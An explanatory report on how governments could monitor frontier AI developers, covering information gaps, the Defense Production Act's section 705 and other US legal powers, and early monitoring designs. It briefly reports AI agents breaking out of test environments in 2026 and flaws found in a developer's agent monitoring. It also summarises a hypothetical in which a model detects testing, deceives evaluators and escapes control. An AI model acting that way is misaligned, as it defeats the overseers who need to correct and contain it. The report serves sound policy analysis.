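# Government monitoring of frontier AI and emergency powers to obtain developers' information

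## What a government would need to know about frontier AI, and how it can find out

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models can write software, answer scientific questions or work through long tasks with little help. A small number of companies, called developers, train them. Governments buy these models, and some governments test or regulate them, but most of what officials know about a new model comes from its developer. Governments monitor frontier AI to learn more about these models, and to learn it sooner.

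### Why developers know more

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. During training, the developer's staff can see how fast the model is improving and where it fails, while outsiders usually first see it as a product when it goes on sale.

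Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once a model is released, a regulator can learn about it without the company's help, through user complaints, academic experiments, news coverage and competitors' analysis of the product. None of these sources exists for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. Officials cannot reliably tell which internal models exist, let alone what those models can do. Governments monitor other dangerous industries more closely. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps inspectors on site, and drug companies must file their trial protocols before testing begins.

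The internal version of a model may also differ from the one on sale. Developers often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal model change company code or start training runs, which no customer's copy could do. So a government that thoroughly tested the public version could still misjudge what the same model does inside the company. Developers also use their internal models to build the next ones, so models that outsiders cannot see influence the ones released later.

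*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) called for public investment in tracking AI. It proposed that governments study published research and products on the market, with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. This approach would work for facial recognition software, but it would miss models that developers haven't made available to customers.

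Secrecy accounts for only part of the gap, because developers do not know everything either. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal deployment, suggests that companies probably test internal systems less systematically than released ones and discover some capabilities only through use, though it does not present this as a finding. If this is true, even an unlimited right to read a developer's files would reveal nothing about questions the developer never investigated.

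### The information at stake

**Computing power and training runs.** The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. An official who knew how many chips a data centre held and how long they ran could estimate that total. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but reach only 40% of that speed in practice, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

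Frontier training runs are hard to hide. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But the computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year, with estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, so a run that looks modest today might produce a model that required a giant run a year or two ago. The size of a run is therefore good evidence that someone is attempting something large, but much weaker evidence of what the resulting model can do.

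**Capability test results.** A government needs to know what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer network. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Test scores need careful reading because the harder tests, in which a model works through a long task by itself, are difficult to run reliably, and the best models are close to the top score on some of them.

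**Internal deployment and the automation of AI research.** AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, before anyone outside notices. One revealing figure would be the share of changes to a developer's training software that a human expert reviews. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend reporting it, along with how long internal models work without a person steering them, whether in seconds, minutes, hours or days. They see a danger in publishing some of this, because news that one company had shifted its computing towards internal use could push rivals to do the same. They recommend giving the public a summary and regulators the detail.

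At least one developer agrees that officials lack information. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress towards recursive self-improvement. The point helped OpenAI's case at the time for a federal framework that would displace state laws on the same risks, but it was still an awkward admission for a developer to volunteer.

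**Security of model weights.** A model's weights are stored as a computer file. For the largest models that anyone can download, the file is about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government would want to know who inside a company can copy that file and whether an outsider has already done so. A company's own assurance is poor evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher at METR, an independent testing organisation, who spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

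**Safety incidents.** An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorisation. More than once in 2026, for example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) broke out of a test environment and into another organisation's computers. Each law defines incidents differently. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute and two security agencies, covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls. OpenAI's proposed reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", which might exclude an escape during training or testing, depending on what "deployed" means.

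### Four jobs, and the bodies that do them

Public argument about AI oversight often runs together four jobs that need different staff and different powers.

Testing a model produces a result about one system on one date. Monitoring the field means repeating and combining such measurements so that officials can see what is changing. Whittlestone and Clark describe it as measurement put into operation over time. A monitoring centre would be a standing government body that gathers and interprets information on frontier AI and warns decision-makers. It would not need any power to regulate companies, which means setting rules and punishing breaches. Responding to an emergency means acting within hours to contain a system or warn its victims. This may require an emergency power, which is one that a government may use only in a declared or defined emergency, or may use more widely during one.

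A government can test a model without having the power to block its release, and the most common mistake is to confuse the two. Executive Order 14409 expressly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. OpenAI's blueprint would go further than the order by requiring developers to submit their most capable models for testing before public release, but the testers could only recommend changes. The company would still decide whether to release the model, and could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

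Tests that begin only when a company is about to release a model are no substitute for monitoring, because they miss models the company keeps internal. OpenAI itself proposes periodic independent assessments for that reason.

Seven bodies recur in any account of who does this work:

- **CAISI, now CAISSI**, is the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. Its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since a presidential order of September 2026.
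- The **Bureau of Industry and Security**, also in the Commerce Department, administers US export controls, including those on advanced AI chips.
- The **National Security Agency (NSA)** intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks; its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** leads the defence of US civilian government networks and helps companies protect critical infrastructure.
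- The **Office of the Director of National Intelligence** coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and its head also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI.
- The **UK AI Security Institute** tests frontier models for the British government.
- The **EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

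None of the seven does all four jobs. CAISSI comes closest to combining testing with monitoring, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page assigns it both to evaluate models and to assess international competition. But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its funding at only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and found that it had stopped publishing its research.

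### Four routes to the information

The quickest route is a **voluntary agreement**. CAISI has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Testing before release requires pre-release access, meaning that government testers receive a model before the public or other customers do. The framework under Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of this access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners.

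A willing company can share information the same day, and it can share the model itself, which most reporting laws do not cover. But a company can legally refuse, and if it agrees, it still chooses what to show. Outsiders may not learn the terms either. The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finished its voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document or the measures that testers would use.

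A **standing legal duty to report** applies whether or not a developer wants to cooperate, because a company that fails to report faces a penalty. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

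Such a duty covers only what the legislature thought of in advance. Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws as they stood in January 2026 and found that both require summaries of risk but not the underlying test data. They also found that neither law sets up an independent check on what companies write or defines "extensively", although the duties for internal use depend on that word. A developer could therefore comply in full while giving the regulator very little information.

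With a **compulsory demand**, a government can get more detailed information. The demand relies on a compulsory information power, which is a legal power to make a company hand over information or face a penalty. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 contains one. An official can use such a power to ask for a named document or the results of a particular test, including information that no reporting form covers. The company may have days or weeks to answer, and longer if it contests the demand in court. If it loses and still refuses, it risks fines or more serious penalties.

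Officials who can demand information still need to know what to ask for and whom to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that under a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, officials could request a developer's code, data and weights, but would first have to know which company to approach. If a system were used only inside the company, they would have no reason to approach it, because the information that would alert them is information they could get only by using the power. This seems to me the best reason for combining a compulsory power with some routine source of information, however thin, so that officials know where to use it.

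**Intelligence collection** does not require developers' cooperation. Agencies can use satellite images, intercepted messages, financial records and human sources. The obvious targets are foreign developers and hidden data centres, which a domestic reporting law cannot reach. Barnett suggests that intelligence agencies look for training runs split across many small sites to avoid notice. He also points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to hide the recruitment of the best of them into a secret programme.

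An intelligence source already in place may report within hours, but developing a new one can take years. The information tends to be fragmentary. A photograph of a power station beside a data centre, for example, doesn't show how a model scored on tests. Smuggled chips can be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that analysts would use to trace them. The law also limits spying on a country's own citizens and companies, which may be why intelligence agencies want to work in the open as well. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that US agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

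### How fast is "real time"?

People who call for real-time monitoring of AI can mean very different speeds. If an agent has escaped its test environment, monitoring needs to work within minutes. Participants in a US government workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A report to a ministry would arrive too late to stop such an event. The developer's own monitoring software has to detect it, and the developer has to shut the agent down, so a government can usefully check beforehand whether the detection and the shutdown work.

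Within days of an incident, a government should learn what happened, warn other companies and decide whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Testing a new model can take weeks, because testers need time to find out what it can do. A large training run also lasts long enough for weekly figures to be informative.

A quarterly figure might be enough in a calm year for slower trends, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Reporting at every major update matters more than the 90-day limit, because developers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time, with no release date to mark the change. Neither California's law nor New York's defines which changes would oblige a developer to update its disclosures before the next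 quarterly summary is due.

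## Powers to demand company information that predate AI law, 1950 to 2022

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the President steer industry towards military needs. The original Act had seven parts, called titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, which ended the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans. Title I (priority contracts and the allocation of goods), Title III (funding) and Title VII (definitions and other powers) survived. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the government compel a company to hand over information. Congress wrote it for a war economy, but its wording is broad enough to cover an AI developer.

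### What section 705 allows

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information from "any person", including companies, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can put the same duty on every company of a certain kind. A subpoena orders one person or company to produce documents or testify, and "or otherwise" allows for a questionnaire. Officials can also inspect a company's premises and property, question its staff under oath, and require it to keep records and write reports.

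The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the President's judgement, to administering or enforcing the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The Act's very broad definition of national defence now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the definition "ever-expanding". He is objecting to subsidies, but the same definition sets the outer limit of the section 705 power.

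Before officials request information under the DPA, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and be sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. For most of the DPA's history, the second condition would have given an AI developer little basis to object. It may do so now, because a developer that gives test results to CAISI or files quarterly summaries with California could argue that the government should check those sources first.

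If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further disobedience as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a large developer. Prison for an executive and contempt penalties, which section 705 does not cap, are more serious threats.

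A company can ask for confidential treatment of the information it provides. Officials then may not publish or disclose it unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The text doesn't specify whether passing an answer to another federal agency counts as disclosure, which would matter to a monitoring centre set up to pool information from several agencies.

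Section 705 would cover most of the information a government wants from a frontier developer, such as chip counts, test scores, logs from internal models, and lists of staff who can copy the weights. Officials can require a report, but the text does not specify whether a company must run a new test to produce one. Read broadly, the right to inspect "property" might let government testers examine the model themselves.

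### One survey, from delegation to answer

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, delegates the president's section 705 power to the Commerce Department. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, surveys the older US laws that might apply to frontier AI. It explains this delegation and reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used the power for "industrial base assessments", which are surveys of industries that matter to defence.

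The bureau's survey of additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) is a recent example. In a notice of 16 November 2026 carried by Newsroom America, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced that it and the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on the cost and delay of getting printed parts approved for military use. This establishes the survey's scope and purpose, as required. The bureau must also determine that no agency already has the figures.

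The bureau then sends the questionnaire to the 500 firms. If it relies on section 705, as it usually does, they must answer. The statute sets no minimum notice, so the bureau can choose the deadline. Each firm can ask the bureau to keep its figures confidential. If officials want the underlying records, the firm can send copies certified under oath instead of bringing the originals to Washington. Anyone who receives a subpoena can bring a lawyer and keep a record of their testimony.

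The bureau combines the answers into a report on the industry. These reports can cover subjects relevant to frontier AI, such as security. Bullock and colleagues point to a 2018 study of the supply chain for the C-17, an Air Force transport aircraft. The study has more than ten pages on what the manufacturers spent on physical and cyber security. The bureau could use a similar questionnaire to ask AI developers how they protect their model weights.

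A survey of this kind describes an industry at one moment. For example, the bureau finished one on information and communications technology in February 2022, and it did not cover later changes. Section 705 does not rule out repeated reports, but Bullock and colleagues call it unusual that the 2023 order required AI developers to report "on an ongoing basis."

### Use in peacetime, and the AI survey of 1994

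Section 705 is not an emergency power, because it requires no declared emergency. According to Bullock and colleagues, at most the information might have to be relevant to national defence as the Act defines it.

When President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the DPA in October 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data from American companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in them. His objection had no legal force, and the law he was signing raised the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $1,000 to $10,000. The 2003 amendment then added industry studies to section 705 without limiting them to wartime, which makes his objection weaker as a reading of the statute than it was in 1992.

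The Commerce Department used its survey powers on AI once in the 1990s, for *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, published in August 1994. Thirty years later, Bullock and colleagues described it as the bureau's last assessment of the sector. The government could have sent out another questionnaire in any of the years between, which saw the arrival of deep learning, the internet giants and the first large language models.

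### The rest of the Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets an agency attach a priority rating to a contract, which requires the supplier to fill that order before unrated ones. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders come first. Executive Order 13603 divides the power among six departments by type of goods. Commerce covers whatever the other five do not, which presumably includes chips and computing services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used priority ratings to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies delivered on the government's schedule.

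Title I also contains a power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which no administration has used since the end of the Cold War. Bullock and colleagues describe how a government might in theory use it to create a licensing system, allocating scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions. They consider this unlikely and call it unprecedentedly aggressive. A more modest proposal is to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. Either use would give officials leverage over a developer, but Title I does not entitle them to learn what its models can do.

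**Title III** lets the government pay for production through purchases, purchase commitments, subsidies, loans and loan guarantees. For most of these incentives, the President must determine that the product is essential to national defence, but he can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. In 2020 the Defense Department awarded $133 million for mask production. In 2025 it used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries.

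An agency can require a company to report information as a condition of funding. Bullock and colleagues suggest doing this with AI companies, but a developer with plenty of private investors could decline the money.

Section 708, in Title VII, lets competitors cooperate under a "voluntary agreement" and gives them a defence in antitrust suits if they show that they kept to its terms. The President or an agency acting for him starts the process, and companies and officials work out the agreement. Before it takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve its purpose, according to the legal site Mondaq. The government normally publishes the agreement and holds the meetings in public, unless national defence or confidentiality requires otherwise. No published court decision has tested how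 far the protection extends.

For AI, section 708 is the most interesting of these tools after section 705. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to tell each other about dangerous capabilities, do safety research together, or agree on a pace for increasing the size of training runs. No company has to join such an agreement. Officials who took part would learn a good deal, but they would have to wait for the agreement to be set up. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported in June 2026 that Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary in charge of defence industry policy, had been working since about September to launch an agreement among munitions makers, and the presidential finding that allowed it had only just come out.

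Title VII could also help the government recruit people who can understand a developer's answers, which might be as useful as the subpoena power. Section 703 lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more. Section 710 allows for a reserve of executives whom the government can call up in a defence emergency, but the reserve had no active units when Bullock and colleagues wrote.

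### How long the Act remains in force

Most of the DPA will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times, but since 2025 the extensions have been unusually short.

The main powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed on 30 September 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* identified the loss of new priority ratings as the most widespread effect on contractors. Agencies also could not make new DPA awards, though contractors generally continued work that was already funded, according to Inside Government Contracts. Congress ended the lapse in November by extending the powers to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence policy act then extended them to 30 September 2026,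 according to the report's February 2026 update.

The latest extension is section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding bill. The text printed in the Congressional Record on 1 September 2026 replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". The President signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so there was no gap this time.

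Government funding runs out on the same day, so the DPA's future probably depends on the same year-end negotiations. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted full-year funding, another short extension (possibly into early 2027), or a mix of the two. A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the DPA to September 2031, raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000, and allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

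Section 705 might outlast the rest of the Act. It gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so if the Act lapsed in December 2026, the power would appear to remain usable until December 2028. A developer's lawyers would surely raise two objections. First, the U.S. Code also refers readers to the Act's general expiry clause for the end of section 705, and the section is not on the Congressional Research Service's list of exempt provisions. (Section 708 is on the list, so voluntary agreements can continue even if the Act lapses.) Second, even if the power survived, the information would still have to serve the administration of an Act that had mostly expired.

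### Powers outside the DPA

**Emergency sanctions.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and demand records of them. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. President Trump used IEEPA in January 2021 to order the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Such rules would help the government identify foreigners renting American computing power, but would give it no information about an American developer that trains a model on its own chips.

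**Emergency control of communications.** Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices, or have the government take them over, after he proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. Bullock and colleagues note that "devices" might include computers and servers, but they think the power is unlikely to be used on AI. The government could use it as leverage over a company, but it includes no right to information.

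Under US export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, either to any country or to certain ones. An "export" can include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Applicants have to tell the bureau what they want to ship, to whom and for what use, which gives officials a record of the trade in advanced chips. Freely available software is generally exempt, so the rules largely don't cover models whose weights a developer has published.

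The bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on particular exports without a public rulemaking. In August 2022 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told investors that it had received such a letter covering exports of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The letter gave the government immediate control over those sales, but any information came later, through licence applications, and only if Nvidia chose to apply.

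The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it issue study orders, which require companies to answer written questions even when the FTC doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. Of the powers outside the Defense Production Act (DPA), this is the closest to section 705 of the DPA. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe, within 45 days, the investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The FTC's job makes it much better suited to asking about markets and consumers than about whether a model can break into a military network. To ask about that, it would need people who could understand the answers.

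The table compares these powers as they apply to a frontier developer.

| Power | Trigger | Reach | Speed | Penalty | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 | Link to the DPA's purposes; no emergency | Records, reports, premises and sworn testimony | Agency sets the deadline; a court fight adds time | Contempt of court; up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Defence industry surveys |
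| DPA Title I | National defence need | Contracts and supplies; little information | Rated orders go ahead of others at once | Court order; fine or prison for wilful refusal | Masks, ventilators, vaccine supplies |
| DPA Title III | Presidential determination, sometimes waived | Firms that accept funding; reporting if the agreement requires it | Depends on negotiation | None for declining | Masks, rare earths, refineries |
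| DPA section 708 | Presidential finding and Attorney General's approval | Whatever the participants agree to share | Months | None for declining | Munitions, nuclear fuel |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Transactions with a foreign interest, and records of them | Immediate once an emergency is declared | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | Economic sanctions |
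| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Proclaimed war, threat of war or other emergency | Stations and devices; no information | Immediate | Fine or prison | Radio in the Second World War |
| Export controls | Listed item, or a letter to one company | Exports, and details in licence applications | Letters take effect on receipt | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | AI chips for China |
| FTC study order | Decision by the commission | Written answers from most kinds of company | 45 days in the 2024 AI study | Court order and daily fines | AI partnerships |

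Bullock and colleagues asked whether the executive could use existing laws to build a full system for tracking AI hardware, tracking and licensing the training of frontier models, and licensing their release. Their short answer was no, because a licensing system on that scale would almost certainly need an act of Congress. They were more hopeful about tracking, for which the government was already using Title VII of the DPA when they wrote.

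They also thought it reasonably likely that the government would use its own contracts to require reports on training or security. It could do this without an emergency, and could require tests that section 705 might not cover. Developers that don't sell to the government could ignore the requirement, and those that do could give up their contracts to avoid the paperwork.

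## The first designs for government monitoring of AI, 2021 to 2024

Laws such as the Defense Production Act let officials question companies, but officials still have to decide what to ask about AI and who should read the answers. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers in universities, think tanks and AI companies wrote several plans for monitoring AI. The earliest plans relied on published research and products on the market. By 2024, some researchers wanted officials to interview developers' staff every month and inspectors to work inside the companies.

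### Measuring AI as governments measure inflation

Whittlestone, a Cambridge University researcher, and Clark, an Anthropic employee, based their proposal on ordinary government statistics. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but in 2021 they learned about AI mostly by occasionally convening experts. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure how AI systems already on the market behave and how fast new capabilities arrive.

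One of their examples was a 2019 NIST study of face recognition. NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups, and published 1,200 pages of technical detail with the results. If officials kept running the same test on the systems on sale, they could see whether the gaps were closing and which products fell short of a standard.

Comparing two sets of results over time can be even more useful. ImageNet is a standard test of how well software labels photographs, and researchers have built harder versions from confusing photographs, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rose on the standard test but stayed flat on the harder ones, the software would be getting more capable without getting more reliable. Similarly, a government that saw AI for cyberattacks improving faster than AI for cyberdefence could put money into cyberdefence.

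To track new capabilities, officials would count papers in each research field, record the best test scores, and estimate how much computing power each result took. Knowing who was using large amounts of computing power would give them an early idea of who might build the next powerful system.

Officials could use the results to check products against regulations or to direct research money to neglected problems. They could also rank systems by fairness or energy efficiency, much as the Energy Star programme rates appliances. A ranking can push companies to improve without a new rule, because few want to come last.

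Whittlestone and Clark did not specify a budget or staff size. The cheapest version of their proposal would fund extra projects in existing agencies, and the most ambitious would create a new department. They expected that in successful versions, the government would choose the questions and keep the core data, while universities and companies would do some of the measuring.

They also saw that a measurement body could fail by producing figures that nobody needed for a decision, so they proposed starting with small pilot projects. Each would serve a part of government that already had a question, such as how AI was changing people's jobs. This is good advice for known problems, but no department will already be asking about an unfamiliar danger.

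The 2021 plan exempted security from its limits on access. Monitoring in that area might draw on classified data or confidential exchanges with companies about emerging threats. The 2024 plans mostly concern the security matters that the 2021 plan treated as an exception.

### What only a government could find out

Whittlestone and Clark had counted on the industry publishing its results. In March 2023, OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and how the company had built its dataset. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a review that the British government helped to fund, uses the report as an example of why ministers shouldn't depend on what developers choose to publish.

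Private monitors had the same problem. Epoch, a non-profit research group, kept a public database of more than 500 AI models. Its staff had to estimate how much computing power developers had used when the developers didn't publish it, and they could miss unreleased models. The AI Incident Database relied on news stories and users' reports, so it probably overrepresented conspicuous failures relative to minor, widespread ones.

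A government can order every developer to report the same figures in the same format. It can also require cloud companies to ask for documentation before they rent out computing power for a training run. Companies may share information with officials that they would never share with a rival.

Almost all the auditors in one survey said their largest barriers were weak enforcement and companies' unwillingness to take part in audits. Confidentiality agreements also restricted what they could publish. An inspector with the right legal powers could overcome all three obstacles.

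The Ada Lovelace Institute urged Britain to start pilot projects at once. The government could ask developers for notice of large training runs, collect figures on computing power from financial reports, import duties and export controls, and keep a national register of AI failures. In a survey of 51 experts, 96% agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. The institute also suggested a central body to deal with developers of general-purpose models, so that the health and financial regulators would not each request information from them separately.

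The review reports that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for one study said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed to run a "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision. It also notes that British powers often don't apply abroad, where many frontier developers are based.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

Statistics are most useful to a government that has months to act. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US government would cope if it had only days or weeks. They borrowed their approach from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing.

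For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the government could detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps. They did this on paper and left wargames to later work. They assumed that AI could speed up AI research, that systems could develop dangerous capabilities and goals of their own, and that safety techniques could fall behind. They did not estimate how likely any of this was, because they thought a plausible threat was enough to justify preparing. That is a reasonable basis for setting up a hotline, but it doesn't help an agency with a fixed budget choose between plausible threats.

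They wrote three full scenarios:

- A developer uses a new model to automate its own research and loses control of it.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help, while the developer is holding the model back to work on safeguards.
- A company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the refusals.

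In the second and third scenarios, the government can do little once the weights are out, because nobody can recall every copy. For these scenarios, Wasil and colleagues therefore concentrate on prevention, through tighter security and limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models. They say that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. That is true of drills and briefings, but a ban on publishing weights would very likely affect innovation.

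The paper divides the work into detection, escalation and response. Escalation means that the official who receives information recognises that it points to a threat and gets it to someone senior. This is the most useful part of the paper, because most other plans assume that the right person will understand the information once the government has it.

For detection, an agency would regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. It would ask about the most impressive and most worrying capabilities, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and how seriously the company took safety. Researchers often notice such things before they show up in formal tests. Employees who didn't want to wait for an interview could call a hotline, whose staff would need enough training to recognise a serious report.

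Resident inspectors would work inside companies whose systems mattered to national security. They would attend meetings, interview staff and see security information that the company kept from outsiders.

A preparedness unit would connect this work to the rest of government. Wasil and colleagues modelled it partly on the White House office for pandemic preparedness, set up after COVID-19. The unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, write emergency plans, test them in regular drills, and alert the president and national security advisers. The idea of a permanent body returned in 2025 and 2026, in proposals for a monitoring centre.

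### Where a warning could get lost

In the first scenario, the developer's current model makes its AI research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the next model will make it ten times faster. Most of the staff expect to solve safety problems as they go. A few are extremely worried but don't know whom in government to tell.

In the scenario, the first sign of trouble is a researcher's impression that work has sped up. If all the proposed instruments were in place, this impression would have to come out in the monthly interviews. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 reporting order, required developers to share safety test results, but it would not have covered something a researcher noticed outside a formal test. The model goes from research assistant to far beyond the best human scientists in a few days to a few months, so at the fast end this could all happen between two interviews.

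The hotline could fill the gap if a worried employee knew about and trusted it. In 2024, former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind warned in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out. They added that ordinary whistleblower protection covered reports of illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

An inspector already inside the company might still see only reassuring test results, because the model in the scenario can tell when someone is testing it and its evaluators don't think they could detect a lie. The model also helps its supporters inside the company argue against colleagues who want stronger safety measures, and an inspector who attended their meetings would hear those arguments too.

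If the inspector raised the alarm anyway, a senior official might hear that an American company was doing research ten times faster and take it for good news. The preparedness unit is meant to prevent this mistake by having people who understand the danger, a list of whom to call, and perhaps a "red line" agreed in advance, such as a certain increase in research speed. Wasil and colleagues don't say where the line should be. It would need to be low enough to give warning in time, but not so low that officials got used to false alarms.

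Once the warning reached the president, the government would have 48 hours to halt development, secure the weights and bring together AI and national security experts. It's unclear what legal power the government would use, but Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would not let officials stop a training run. The paper leaves how to shut down a data centre quickly to future work.

### Sending different information to different people

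Developers have reasons to disclose as little as possible, since a report may help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed reducing these risks by giving each recipient only part of the information. Some of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would have to report under such a system.

Only the government would learn how a developer trains its models, including the data and computing power it uses and its plans for future runs. The government, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. If someone stole a model's weights, for example, rivals could learn how the thief got in but not how the developer had built the model.

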